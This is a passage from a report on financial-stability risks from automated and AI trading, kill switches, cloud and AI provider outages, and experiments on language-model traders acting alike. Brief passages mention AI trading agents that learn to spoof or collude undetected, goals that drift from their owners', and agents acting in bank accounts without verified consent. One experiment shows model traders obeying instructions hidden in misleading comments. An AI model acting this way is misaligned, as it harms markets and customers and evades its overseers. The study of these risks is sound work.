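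Knight could have ended its losses at any point by shutting down one system. But on 6 May 2010, stopping the fund's program at 2:45 would have left more than half of the selling in place, and the firms that switched off their systems helped cause the second crisis. A control that works well for a fault at one firm may therefore be useless, or even harmful, when the problem comes from interactions between firms.

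### How halts, price bands and kill switches work

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the crash didn't trigger them because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost a further 573 points, or 5.5%, in five minutes. The total fall was about 9%. Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013 and based them on the broader S&P 500. They also introduced price bands for individual stocks.

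| Control | What it stops | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close (15 minutes), or 20% (rest of the day) |
| Price band | Trades in one share outside a moving range | For most large shares, a price more than 5% from the average of the last five minutes |
| Kill switch | One firm's or one system's orders | A decision by staff, or a breach of a preset limit |

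The first response to the crash was a pilot scheme, simpler than a price band, that began in June 2010. It paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if the share's price had moved 10% in the previous five. In September the SEC extended the scheme to the Russell 1000, a wider index, and to some exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. But such a pause begins only after someone has traded at a bad price.

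A price band prevents the bad trade itself. If a share has averaged $100 over the last five minutes, nobody can sell it for less than $95, so no trade can happen at a stub quote of one cent. A sell order with no buyer at $95 or more has to wait. If the market is still at the limit after 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band is wider for smaller companies and near the end of the day.

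A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It can operate inside the firm, or at the broker or exchange that handles its orders. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to run automatic checks that reject orders above preset limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under that rule, with a fine of $12 million. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. When Knight's system stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy.

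### Whether halts calm a market

The five-second pause in the E-mini is the most famous success of a trading halt, because the price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed. Regulators concluded that pauses give people time to think and algorithms time to reset. At a June 2010 meeting, CME's representative credited the pause with part of the recovery, according to minutes from the SEC and CFTC (2010). But CME had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

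One long-standing objection to trading halts is that they can cause the fall they are meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt at a certain price may rush to sell first, which pushes the market towards that price. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models one version, in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell as the threshold approaches because they can't reduce their holdings during a halt. In this model, the prospect of a halt makes the market more volatile just above the threshold and more likely to reach it.

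China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rule paused the market for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed it for the day after a fall of 7%. On 4 January, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the market reopening after the pause. On 7 January it did so in about one minute, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had good reason to sell quickly. But the market might have fallen as far without the rule.

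American thresholds are further apart than China's were, and the results were better. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and the index did not reach the next threshold, a 13% fall, on any of them. A 2021 review by the exchanges found that the halts had calmed the market, with no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own system, and four halts in one month are a small sample. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the design of a halt matters as much as having one.

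Pausing trading in single shares can disrupt the pricing of ETFs that hold them. On 24 August 2015 the new controls triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, and many ETFs traded far from the value of the shares they held. Traders estimate an ETF's value from the prices of the shares it holds, which is hard when some of those shares have stopped trading. CME had raised a similar concern at the June 2010 meeting, when it recommended different circuit-breaker rules for index ETFs and single shares.

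A trading pause seems most useful when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily missing, as happened in the E-mini. It helps less if investors have a lasting reason to sell, or if the pause keeps them from seeing prices they need.

### What changes when trading systems learn

The fund's program and Knight's software followed fixed rules. An engineer could read the code afterwards and find the missing price limit or the outdated server. A system that learns from experience may have no such line of code to find, and its behaviour can change after its owner has tested it.

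Trading systems that learn can also sell into a market with few buyers, respond to volume that their own trades created, or withdraw at the same moment, because the market conditions that made 2010 dangerous don't depend on how a program chooses its trades. Learning systems might cope better than the 2010 programs if their training included a crash, since a system that has lost money by selling too fast could learn to slow down. But real crashes are rare, so most of that training would have to come from simulations.

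Trading systems that learn also complicate the controls. A system trained in markets with circuit breakers could discover that selling just before a threshold is profitable, even if nobody told it the threshold existed. It might also learn to spoof without anyone intending manipulation. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, raised related concerns in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned that "deep trading agents", which their human colleagues may not fully understand, could amplify shocks or collude undetected. He added that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

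### Proposals for an AI kill switch

British regulators have since become more worried. In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026 MPs on Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Financial Policy Committee has since asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do further work on AI agents in payments and markets.

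In her June 2026 speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She was worried about agents reacting alike to the same event, especially if their goals had drifted from those their owners set. She also suggested that agents' goals could include market stability. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design choices make agents sell at the same time. Experiments with language models as traders have begun to address the same question.

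In September, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). That month, the Financial Policy Committee also assessed what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

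Breeden did not propose a trigger, and choosing one is the hard part. A price trigger needs no information about who is trading, so America's existing 7% rule would halt trading in a crash that AI caused. Britain has less protection because the London Stock Exchange pauses trading in individual shares but has no market-wide halt.

A switch that stopped only AI systems could act earlier and leave other traders free to continue. But someone would have to know which orders came from AI, and whether the AI was at fault or reacting sensibly to bad news. The switch could also repeat the second crisis of 2010. If AI systems were doing much of the buying, switching them all off would remove those buyers just when sellers needed them. And if many firms' agents ran on one company's model, shutting down that model would stop them all at once, including those working properly.

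## Outages at shared cloud and AI providers

A fault at a shared supplier can stop many firms' systems, just as a kill switch would. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, rents out the computers and storage on which other organisations run their software. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, shops and public services in several countries. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong, almost minute by minute.

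### How AWS lost an address

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. Programs look up DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System, an internet directory, converts the name into the numeric addresses of machines that can respond. Those machines change constantly, so AWS had automated its directory entries. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the latest list into effect. They ran independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

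Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another Enactor had installed a much newer list there. The slow Enactor overwrote the new list with its old one. The other Enactor then ran its routine clean-up, which deletes lists that are many versions out of date, and deleted the old list even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's entry with no addresses and in a state that the automation couldn't repair. This was interference inside a single company, since either Enactor would have worked properly without the other.

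From 11:48 p.m., programs could not find the network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. because the recovery overloaded other parts of AWS one after another.

| What failed | Pacific time | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Its directory entry was empty |
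| Starting and connecting new servers | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | The system that manages servers needed DynamoDB, then had a backlog |
| Some load balancers, which share out traffic between servers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | New servers went into use before their network settings arrived |

Each of AWS's physical servers has a lease with a management program, which has to check on the server every few minutes to keep the lease active. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to lapse when DynamoDB failed. Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and it had to queue them again.

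A program can be fully busy without finishing any requests in time. Suppose it handles 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It can clear a queue of 1,000 in time, but if 5,000 arrive together, the last 4,000 expire while they wait. The program still works through them, and by the time it reaches the repeat attempts, those have expired too. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

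The load balancers then made the outage worse. They regularly test the machines behind them and remove any that don't respond. The test system was using new servers whose network settings hadn't arrived, so some tests failed even though the machines were healthy. The load balancers removed those machines, put them back after the next successful test, and removed them again. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the cycle. Automatic removal was a sensible local precaution, but like the trading firms' automatic pauses in 2010, it cut supply when there was already too little.

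### Who lost service

Navy Federal, the largest credit union in the United States, confirmed that the AWS outage had disrupted several of its services, according to American Banker's *Navy Federal, Truist, Chime among victims of AWS outage*. Customers of Truist, Ally, Chime and Venmo also reported problems, though user reports are weaker evidence than a company's confirmation because an unrelated fault can happen on the same day. The outage also affected Amazon's own shop and, in Britain, Lloyds Bank and the website of the tax authority, HMRC. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) also lists the workplace software companies Slack and Atlassian.

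Some fallback arrangements failed along with the main service. AWS also runs a call-centre service, so a company whose website had stopped could also have callers getting busy tones or silence. AWS's customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. The support centre had switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account details was returning invalid answers, which locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that system only if it gave no answer.

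Using AWS regions outside Virginia only partly protected customers. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region because the software looked up their permissions in Virginia. Customers who had paid for live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep working from those copies.

### A security update, a power cut and a day without email

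In July 2024, CrowdStrike corrected a faulty update long before its customers recovered. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed couldn't download the correction. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites two later outages, at Google Cloud and Microsoft, as evidence that trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an underground cable fault cut power to a London data centre at 6:53 a.m. on 20 October 2026. The site has two main power feeds, but one was disconnected for repairs. Batteries could carry the load for about five minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, but the generators never received the signal to do so. The disconnected feed's sensor was on the grid side of the open switch, where there was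 still voltage, so the control system registered a working supply. A backup controller didn't help because it ran the same logic and read the same sensors.

The power cut affected one of three zones in Google's London region. Customers' systems automatically moved work to the other two zones and overloaded them, and some moves failed for lack of capacity. If three equal zones each run at 60% of capacity, losing one pushes the other two to 90%, but if they each run at 70%, the other two would need 105%. Service returned for most customers after just over six hours. Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) reports disruption to online services at several banks. Complaints about Lloyds, the property site Rightmove and the delivery company DPD also rose, though InternetUA's *Збій Google Cloud у Європі порушив роботу банківських застосунків і сервісів* (2026) cautions that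 this doesn't prove Google was responsible for all the problems.

A Microsoft outage began on 12 November 2026 and lasted more than 24 hours. A routine capacity upgrade set off a cascade of server failures that affected at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). The outage disrupted services including Outlook email, Teams meeting software and the Copilot AI assistant. New Zealand stopped processing all visa applications, and a Colorado jail couldn't take bail payments online because staff weren't receiving the notification emails, according to Bickerton's *Microsoft Outage hits global operations* (2026).

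A Microsoft outage disrupted the email that some financial firms used to check trades. Staff switched to phone calls, which left more work for the teams that settle the trades, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026).

None of these outages caused a financial crisis, but Oakes, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, has described how one might. If an outage stops payments, firms waiting for money may be unable to pay what they owe. An outage can also cause losses at an important institution, or lead customers to doubt that their money is safe. All three dangers grow the longer an outage lasts.

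### What AI adds

CNA's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) reports that Microsoft said the cause of its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". AI matters here mainly because an AI provider is another supplier that many firms share, and it often runs on the same few clouds.

AI companies have had similar failures. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which other companies' products use to access its models, were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. OpenAI reported that it had installed a new monitoring program that made every machine in its clusters send demanding requests to the clusters' control systems, overwhelming those of the largest clusters. Engineers soon identified the cause, but they needed those control systems to remove the program. Products that relied on OpenAI's models and had no alternative lost their AI features until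 engineers could restore service.

An AI service can also fail because the cloud provider it runs on fails. When Google Cloud broke down on 12 June 2025, users reported trouble with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to EMARKETER's *Google Cloud outage is latest case of pushing infrastructure*. The internet services company Cloudflare lost several products for nearly two and a half hours because they relied on Google. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Cloudflare accepted that "we are ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies". The same failure took down Persona, which verifies identities for other companies, according to Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025). A lender that used Persona to approve new customers would have had to stop approving them, even if it had no contract with Google.

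AI lengthens the chain of suppliers a company depends on. A bank may buy complaint-handling software from a vendor whose product calls a language model that runs on a cloud. If the bank's own systems, the vendor's product, the model and the cloud each work 99.5% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 98% of the time. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, which may change models without telling the bank.

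### Finding hidden dependencies

Firms can't plan for outages at suppliers they don't know they depend on. From 18 March 2027, UK regulators will require financial firms to report their important outside suppliers in a common format. A single firm can't tell from its own records which suppliers many other firms also depend on, but regulators will be able to look for them by combining the reports.

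A list of suppliers won't always show which functions would stop if one of them failed. Chlorine hurt 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after a Microsoft outage blocked warning messages, according to Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*. The hotel could have listed Microsoft as a supplier without anyone connecting it with guest safety. Mapping dependencies has to start from a function, such as warning people about chlorine or paying wages, and follow everything it needs. Even then, a firm may discover a missed link only by cutting off the supplier in a test.

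### When a second provider helps

How much a second AI provider helps in an outage depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time because of its own faults, each cloud is down 0.5% of the time, and all these outages are independent.

| Arrangement | Time with no model available |
|---|---|
| One provider | 1.5% |
| Two providers on the same cloud | 0.51% |
| Two providers on separate clouds | 0.02% |

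Adding a second AI provider on the same cloud cuts the bank's downtime by about two-thirds. If the second provider runs on a different cloud instead, the remaining downtime falls by a further factor of more than 20.

The calculation assumes that the second provider can take the extra work. Google's neighbouring zones couldn't take all of the extra work they received, and AI providers could face the same problem on a larger scale if one of them failed and its customers all switched to another. A bank can reserve capacity in advance, but then it pays for computers that mostly stand idle.

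It also assumes that the bank's software works with either model. Developers adjust their instructions to suit one model, and a replacement may format its answers differently, refuse some requests or make different mistakes. In the cheating experiments described earlier, models with the same task and instructions behaved very differently. A bank that switches models during an outage may therefore restore service but make different decisions. It could reduce that risk by sending the second model a share of real work every day and comparing its results with the first model's.

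Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its services on several clouds at once, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Because each cloud carries live traffic, the company knows that each one works and doesn't have to start an untested backup in an emergency. Using several AI models this way is harder because, unlike clouds running identical software, they will not give identical answers.

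### Recovering when the supplier is still down

The Financial Policy Committee wants firms to be able to restore vital services after a severe failure. It mentions backup data that nobody can alter, rebuilding important systems from bare machines, and moving to a separate environment. The recovery tools must also be separate, as OpenAI's engineers found when they were locked out. A firm that keeps its passwords, staff contacts and recovery instructions on the cloud that has failed may be unable to begin recovery.

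If a bank can't recover quickly, another organisation could temporarily provide its most basic services. Card networks already do this on a small scale by approving some payments for banks whose systems don't respond. In the United States, an industry body called Sheltered Harbor sets a standard under which banks store an encrypted copy of customers' account data every night in a common format. If a bank's systems fail, another platform can load the copy and give customers access to their money. But the copy doesn't include payments made after it was stored, so someone has to reconcile the accounts afterwards. The other platform also has to be running, so it can't depend on the same failed cloud.

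The Bank of England is working with the industry to identify the minimum payment and market activities that would have to continue through a severe disruption. It has started with retail and wholesale payments and the settlement of trades in UK government bonds. The aim is to find out whether firms' workarounds would be enough collectively. For example, ten banks could each have a sound plan to move to the same second provider, and only a test in which all ten lose the first provider at once would show that the plans can't work together.

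MPs on the Treasury Committee asked for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank of England replied on 1 April 2026 that such tests are valuable and that it was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational exercises. It didn't commit to a separate test. An industry group the Bank co-chairs has published two scenarios for firms to practise, but both concern attackers who use AI, and neither covers the accidental loss of an AI supplier.

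### Oversight of critical suppliers in Britain and the EU

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks but not their suppliers. In Britain, a 2023 Act changed this by allowing the Treasury, generally on the regulators' recommendation, to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier jointly.

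The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated supplier must map the people, technology and other suppliers behind its critical services, test each year whether it could keep those services going in severe conditions, and report serious incidents. The regulators can demand information, investigate, publicly censure a supplier, and restrict its business with financial firms. But banning a major cloud provider would cause much of the disruption the regime is meant to prevent. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

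The rules applied to no one for the first 18 months. The Treasury Committee complained in its report on AI that it was "not clear to us why HM Treasury has been so slow", and called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The Bank replied in its April letter that preparations were advancing and that Treasury officials were gathering the evidence they needed, but it didn't explain the delay.

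The Treasury has since designated nine companies. Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle came under the regime on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added the data company Bloomberg, the payment and financial technology firms Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, and BlackRock, which supplies the investment platform Aladdin. It has told MPs it intends to designate "only a small number" of providers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

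The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose the suppliers without a finance ministry, and published their first list on 18 November 2025, according to Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. By July 2026 the list covered 19 suppliers, including the four cloud companies on the British list, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. One of the authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can inspect it, make recommendations, and impose daily fines if it refuses to cooperate with an investigation. The recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort national regulators can order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores them.

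Both lists include European subsidiaries of American companies, whose systems may depend on equipment elsewhere. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers. The AWS fault arose in Virginia, so a British or European inspector would have had to examine software there to find it. International coordination could help. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the G20 countries, made sound practices for financial firms' use of AI one of its priorities for 2026.

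It is too early to tell whether designation makes suppliers more reliable. Google Cloud's London failure came 14 weeks after its designation, before a full year of mapping and testing. The cause was a weakness that stopped the generators from starting only when one power feed was disconnected and the other failed. A realistic test might expose this kind of weakness.

Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft supply AI models, but British oversight covers only the specific services of a designated company that are critical to finance. The Bank has said it could oversee an AI provider in this way if a failure of the provider's services would threaten financial stability. However, the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the regime would "only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". One reason is that oversight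 extends only to the resilience of a supplier's services, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states. A model could give every bank the same bad advice without any interruption to its service.

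## Experiments on whether AI traders sell together

Many funds may sell the same assets on the same day because they took the same bad advice from an AI model, or because they are copying each other, which is called herding. Researchers test for herding by giving each trader different information and checking whether traders ignore it to follow the crowd. To see whether traders act alike without copying each other, they give everyone the same information and compare the orders.

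### Why similar traders don't cancel out

In a large market, independent mistakes mostly cancel out, because one trader sells too much while another buys too much. Correlation measures how closely two traders' orders move together, from 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for orders that always move in step. Suppose there are *N* traders, each trader's order has variance *s*², and any two orders have correlation *r*. The variance of the average order is then:

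s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

The second term shrinks as more traders join, but the first stays the same however many there are. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which gives the typical size of the traders' joint push on the price:

| Correlation (*r*) | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32*s* | 0.10*s* | 0.03*s* |
| 0.1 | 0.44*s* | 0.33*s* | 0.32*s* |
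| 0.5 | 0.74*s* | 0.71*s* | 0.71*s* |

With 100 traders, a correlation of 0.5 makes the joint push seven times as large as it would be with independent traders, and even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples it. A supervisor who examined traders one at a time would miss this, because each trader's own orders vary by the same amount in every row. A large joint push can be helpful, though, as when everyone buys an underpriced share and the price rises to where it should be.

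### Language models in a herding experiment

In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino published a herding experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. In groups of eight, they traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Before trading, each person received a private signal, white or blue, that was right 70% of the time, and could see what earlier traders had done. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment for the US Federal Reserve, replacing the people with Meta's Llama 3, Amazon's Nova Pro and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, all of them language models.

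In the simplest version, traders never gain by copying others. The price starts at 50, and a purchase raises it to 70 because the buyer probably had a good hint about the asset's value. If the next trader has a bad hint, the two cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 to that trader, who should sell at 70. People followed their own hints, good or bad, in 46% of decisions, compared with 61% for the language models. The figures rise to 65% and 90% if they include decisions to follow one kind of hint and stay out of the market on the other.

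In another version, copying can be profitable because the price reacts too slowly. The computer sets the price as if there were only a 15% chance of any news, so two purchases in a row raise it to just 58. A trader with a hint knows there is news and can therefore learn more from those purchases. Even if the hint is bad, that trader should value the asset at about 69 and buy.

Across the versions, the language models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions and people in 46% to 51%. The models traded in one direction regardless of their hints in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

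Hansen and Lee call it "rational" for a model to follow its own hint, but the models did this even when copying would have earned more. A firm that wants its trading agent to make money would try to correct this. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was the best strategy, they began to herd, though still not readily. So the low rate of herding depended partly on what the models had been told.

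The models traded much as before when Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, but they made very few rational choices when the colours were reversed. A hundred trading agents with this weakness could make the same mistake at the same time without seeing each other's trades.

### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Investors may also sell because others are selling, even if they learn nothing from those sales. Suppose ten investors each have £100 in a fund. Its assets will grow by 10% if the fund keeps them, but fetch only 80p in the pound if it sells them early. If everyone stays, each investor ends up with £110. If five leave with £100 each, the fund has to sell £625 of assets to pay them, and the five who stayed end up with £82.50 each. So an investor should leave if at least three others will, and otherwise stay.

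*Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests AI investors in this kind of situation. In theory, everyone should leave if the fund's investment is weak and stay if it is strong, and either outcome is possible in between. The paper compares language models with Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how well each choice pays.

The Q-learning programs and the language models both behaved as predicted when the investment was clearly weak or clearly strong. In between, the Q-learning programs settled on a cut-off, and they all left below it and stayed above it. Some language models left while others stayed, because copies with identical instructions had different expectations of what the others would do.

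Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, which should make no difference to an investor who cares only about the expected return. The risk made little difference to the language models, but the Q-learning programs left too often, even when the investment was strong. The researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

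Suppose that leaving always pays £100, while staying pays £120 nine times out of ten and nothing the other time, for an average of £108. A program that stays five times and encounters one default averages only £96. It then switches to leaving and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. About 41% of programs would encounter at least one default in the first five times they stay. Programs that keep trying both options can recover, so the size of the bias depends on how much they explore.

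The language models coordinated better when each received a slightly different estimate of the investment's strength. Each could use its own estimate to judge what the others had probably seen, and they settled close to the cut-off that theory predicts. Giving agents different information therefore doesn't always make them act differently.

### More capable models, more similar orders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models place similar orders. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They then removed the part of each model's orders that this gap explained and compared the rest. Buying the same underpriced share therefore would not make two models count as similar, but overreacting to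 the same analyst would.

Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, the remaining orders matched more closely when the two models were more capable. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and the variance of the average would not fall below about 0.010 however many models Ross and colleagues averaged. These figures imply a correlation of almost 0.5, close to the bottom row of the table above.

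Models from the same company were not significantly more similar than models from different companies. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more suppliers would not address the main cause of similarity, but their evidence for this is weak. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, but their 21 pairs cover only seven models. Only three of those pairs are from the same company, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The link with capability is also less certain than the number of pairs might suggest, because each model appears in six of them. Most of the models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

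To see how similar orders affect a market, the researchers simulated 100 rounds of trading in one stock. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when the copies made up more of the market. When they did all the trading, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it reacted most cautiously to a wrong price.

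Misinformation reversed this benefit. In every round, Ross and colleagues showed all the agents eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. Suppose the share trades at 100 and the displayed estimate of 120 is correct. An agent that believes the comments lowers the estimate to between 84 and 90, so it sells when it should buy. When language models did all the trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of purely random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's pushed the price in the right direction. With neutral comments, all of the three models' orders did.

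The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow instructions hidden in the text they read. Every agent saw the same comments and nobody contradicted them, which would be rare in a real market. The results show how much damage shared misinformation can do, but not how often such damage would occur.

The experiments also leave a gap in the argument that more capable models make markets riskier. The researchers measured correlation between different models in one test, then simulated markets that each contained copies of a single model. They never compared a market of similar models with a market of dissimilar ones. Even with neutral comments, volatility rose as language models took over more of the trading. Some of this increase may be harmless, since a price that tracks value has to move when value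 changes suddenly.

### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Decision | What the AI investors knew | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Buy, sell or stay out | A private hint and earlier trades | Models rarely herded unless told when it paid |
| Anand and colleagues | Stay in a fund or leave | The investment's strength, exactly or roughly | Q-learning programs left together too often, while language models often split |
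| Ross and colleagues | How much to buy or sell | The same prices and commentary for everyone | Models acted alike, which helped or harmed depending on the information |

Much of the disagreement comes from the information the researchers supplied. Hansen and Lee's models relied on their own hints, which differed, so their trades differed too. The models in Ross and colleagues' markets also relied on the information they were given, but they all had the same information, so they traded alike. A model that ignores what other traders do therefore protects a market only if it has information the others lack.

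Whether agents act alike also depends on the task. An agent can work out whether a share is cheap from its price and an estimate of its value, so agents with the same figures tend to agree. But whether to leave a fund depends on what other investors will do, which agents may not be able to work out from the figures. This would explain why identical language models split in the fund experiment but moved together in the share market.

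The results also varied by model. Hansen and Lee's main figures average four models, but Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 usually followed both kinds of hint, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro often acted on one kind and did not trade on the other. Firms that build on these models would add their own data, instructions and risk limits, which could make their agents less alike than the models alone.

Regulators cannot use any of these experiments to estimate how likely a joint sale is in a real market. The traders had no lenders who could force them to sell, as the indebted fund in the earlier example did, and no competitors who could profit by buying when they sold too cheaply. Debt would make joint selling worse, and such competitors would limit it. There is also little real AI trading to study. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that firms did not yet widely use generative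 AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

### Project Logos

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is developing a simulated test market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models will act as portfolio managers, dividing money between investments over time, and the central banks will observe how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

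The project will compare language models with asset managers that follow fixed rules. This comparison matters because conventional programs can also sell together, as they did in 2010. If the rule-based managers' decisions are just as correlated, replacing them with language models may not add much risk. The central banks also want to know which conditions strengthen or weaken the correlation. Knowing this would be more useful to a regulator than a single correlation figure.

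### Bank runs at machine speed

Depositors could also act together through AI agents. In a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* in Milan on 16 November, Barr (2026) warned that an agent managing a customer's money could move deposits immediately if it detects a better interest rate elsewhere or a sign that the bank is in trouble. *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026) quotes Barr's warning of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks and regulators to respond in their usual ways.

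Bank runs were already fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next, but regulators closed the bank first. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers risked losing money if they waited. Many people with insured savings don't move their money even when another bank pays more, and banks rely on this when they make long-term loans. AI agents could make those deposits less dependable, even in calm times, by moving them to banks that pay more.

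*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that AI agents will cause a bank run any time soon. But inertia protects banks only until customers let agents decide when to move their money. Agents' limited access to accounts is a more immediate obstacle. *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that US banks are restricting outside agents because of concerns about unauthorised payments, security and liability. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts and could not verify that the customers had agreed.

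Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the Federal Reserve's survey contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. This is weak evidence about bank runs, because they were concerned about cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint.

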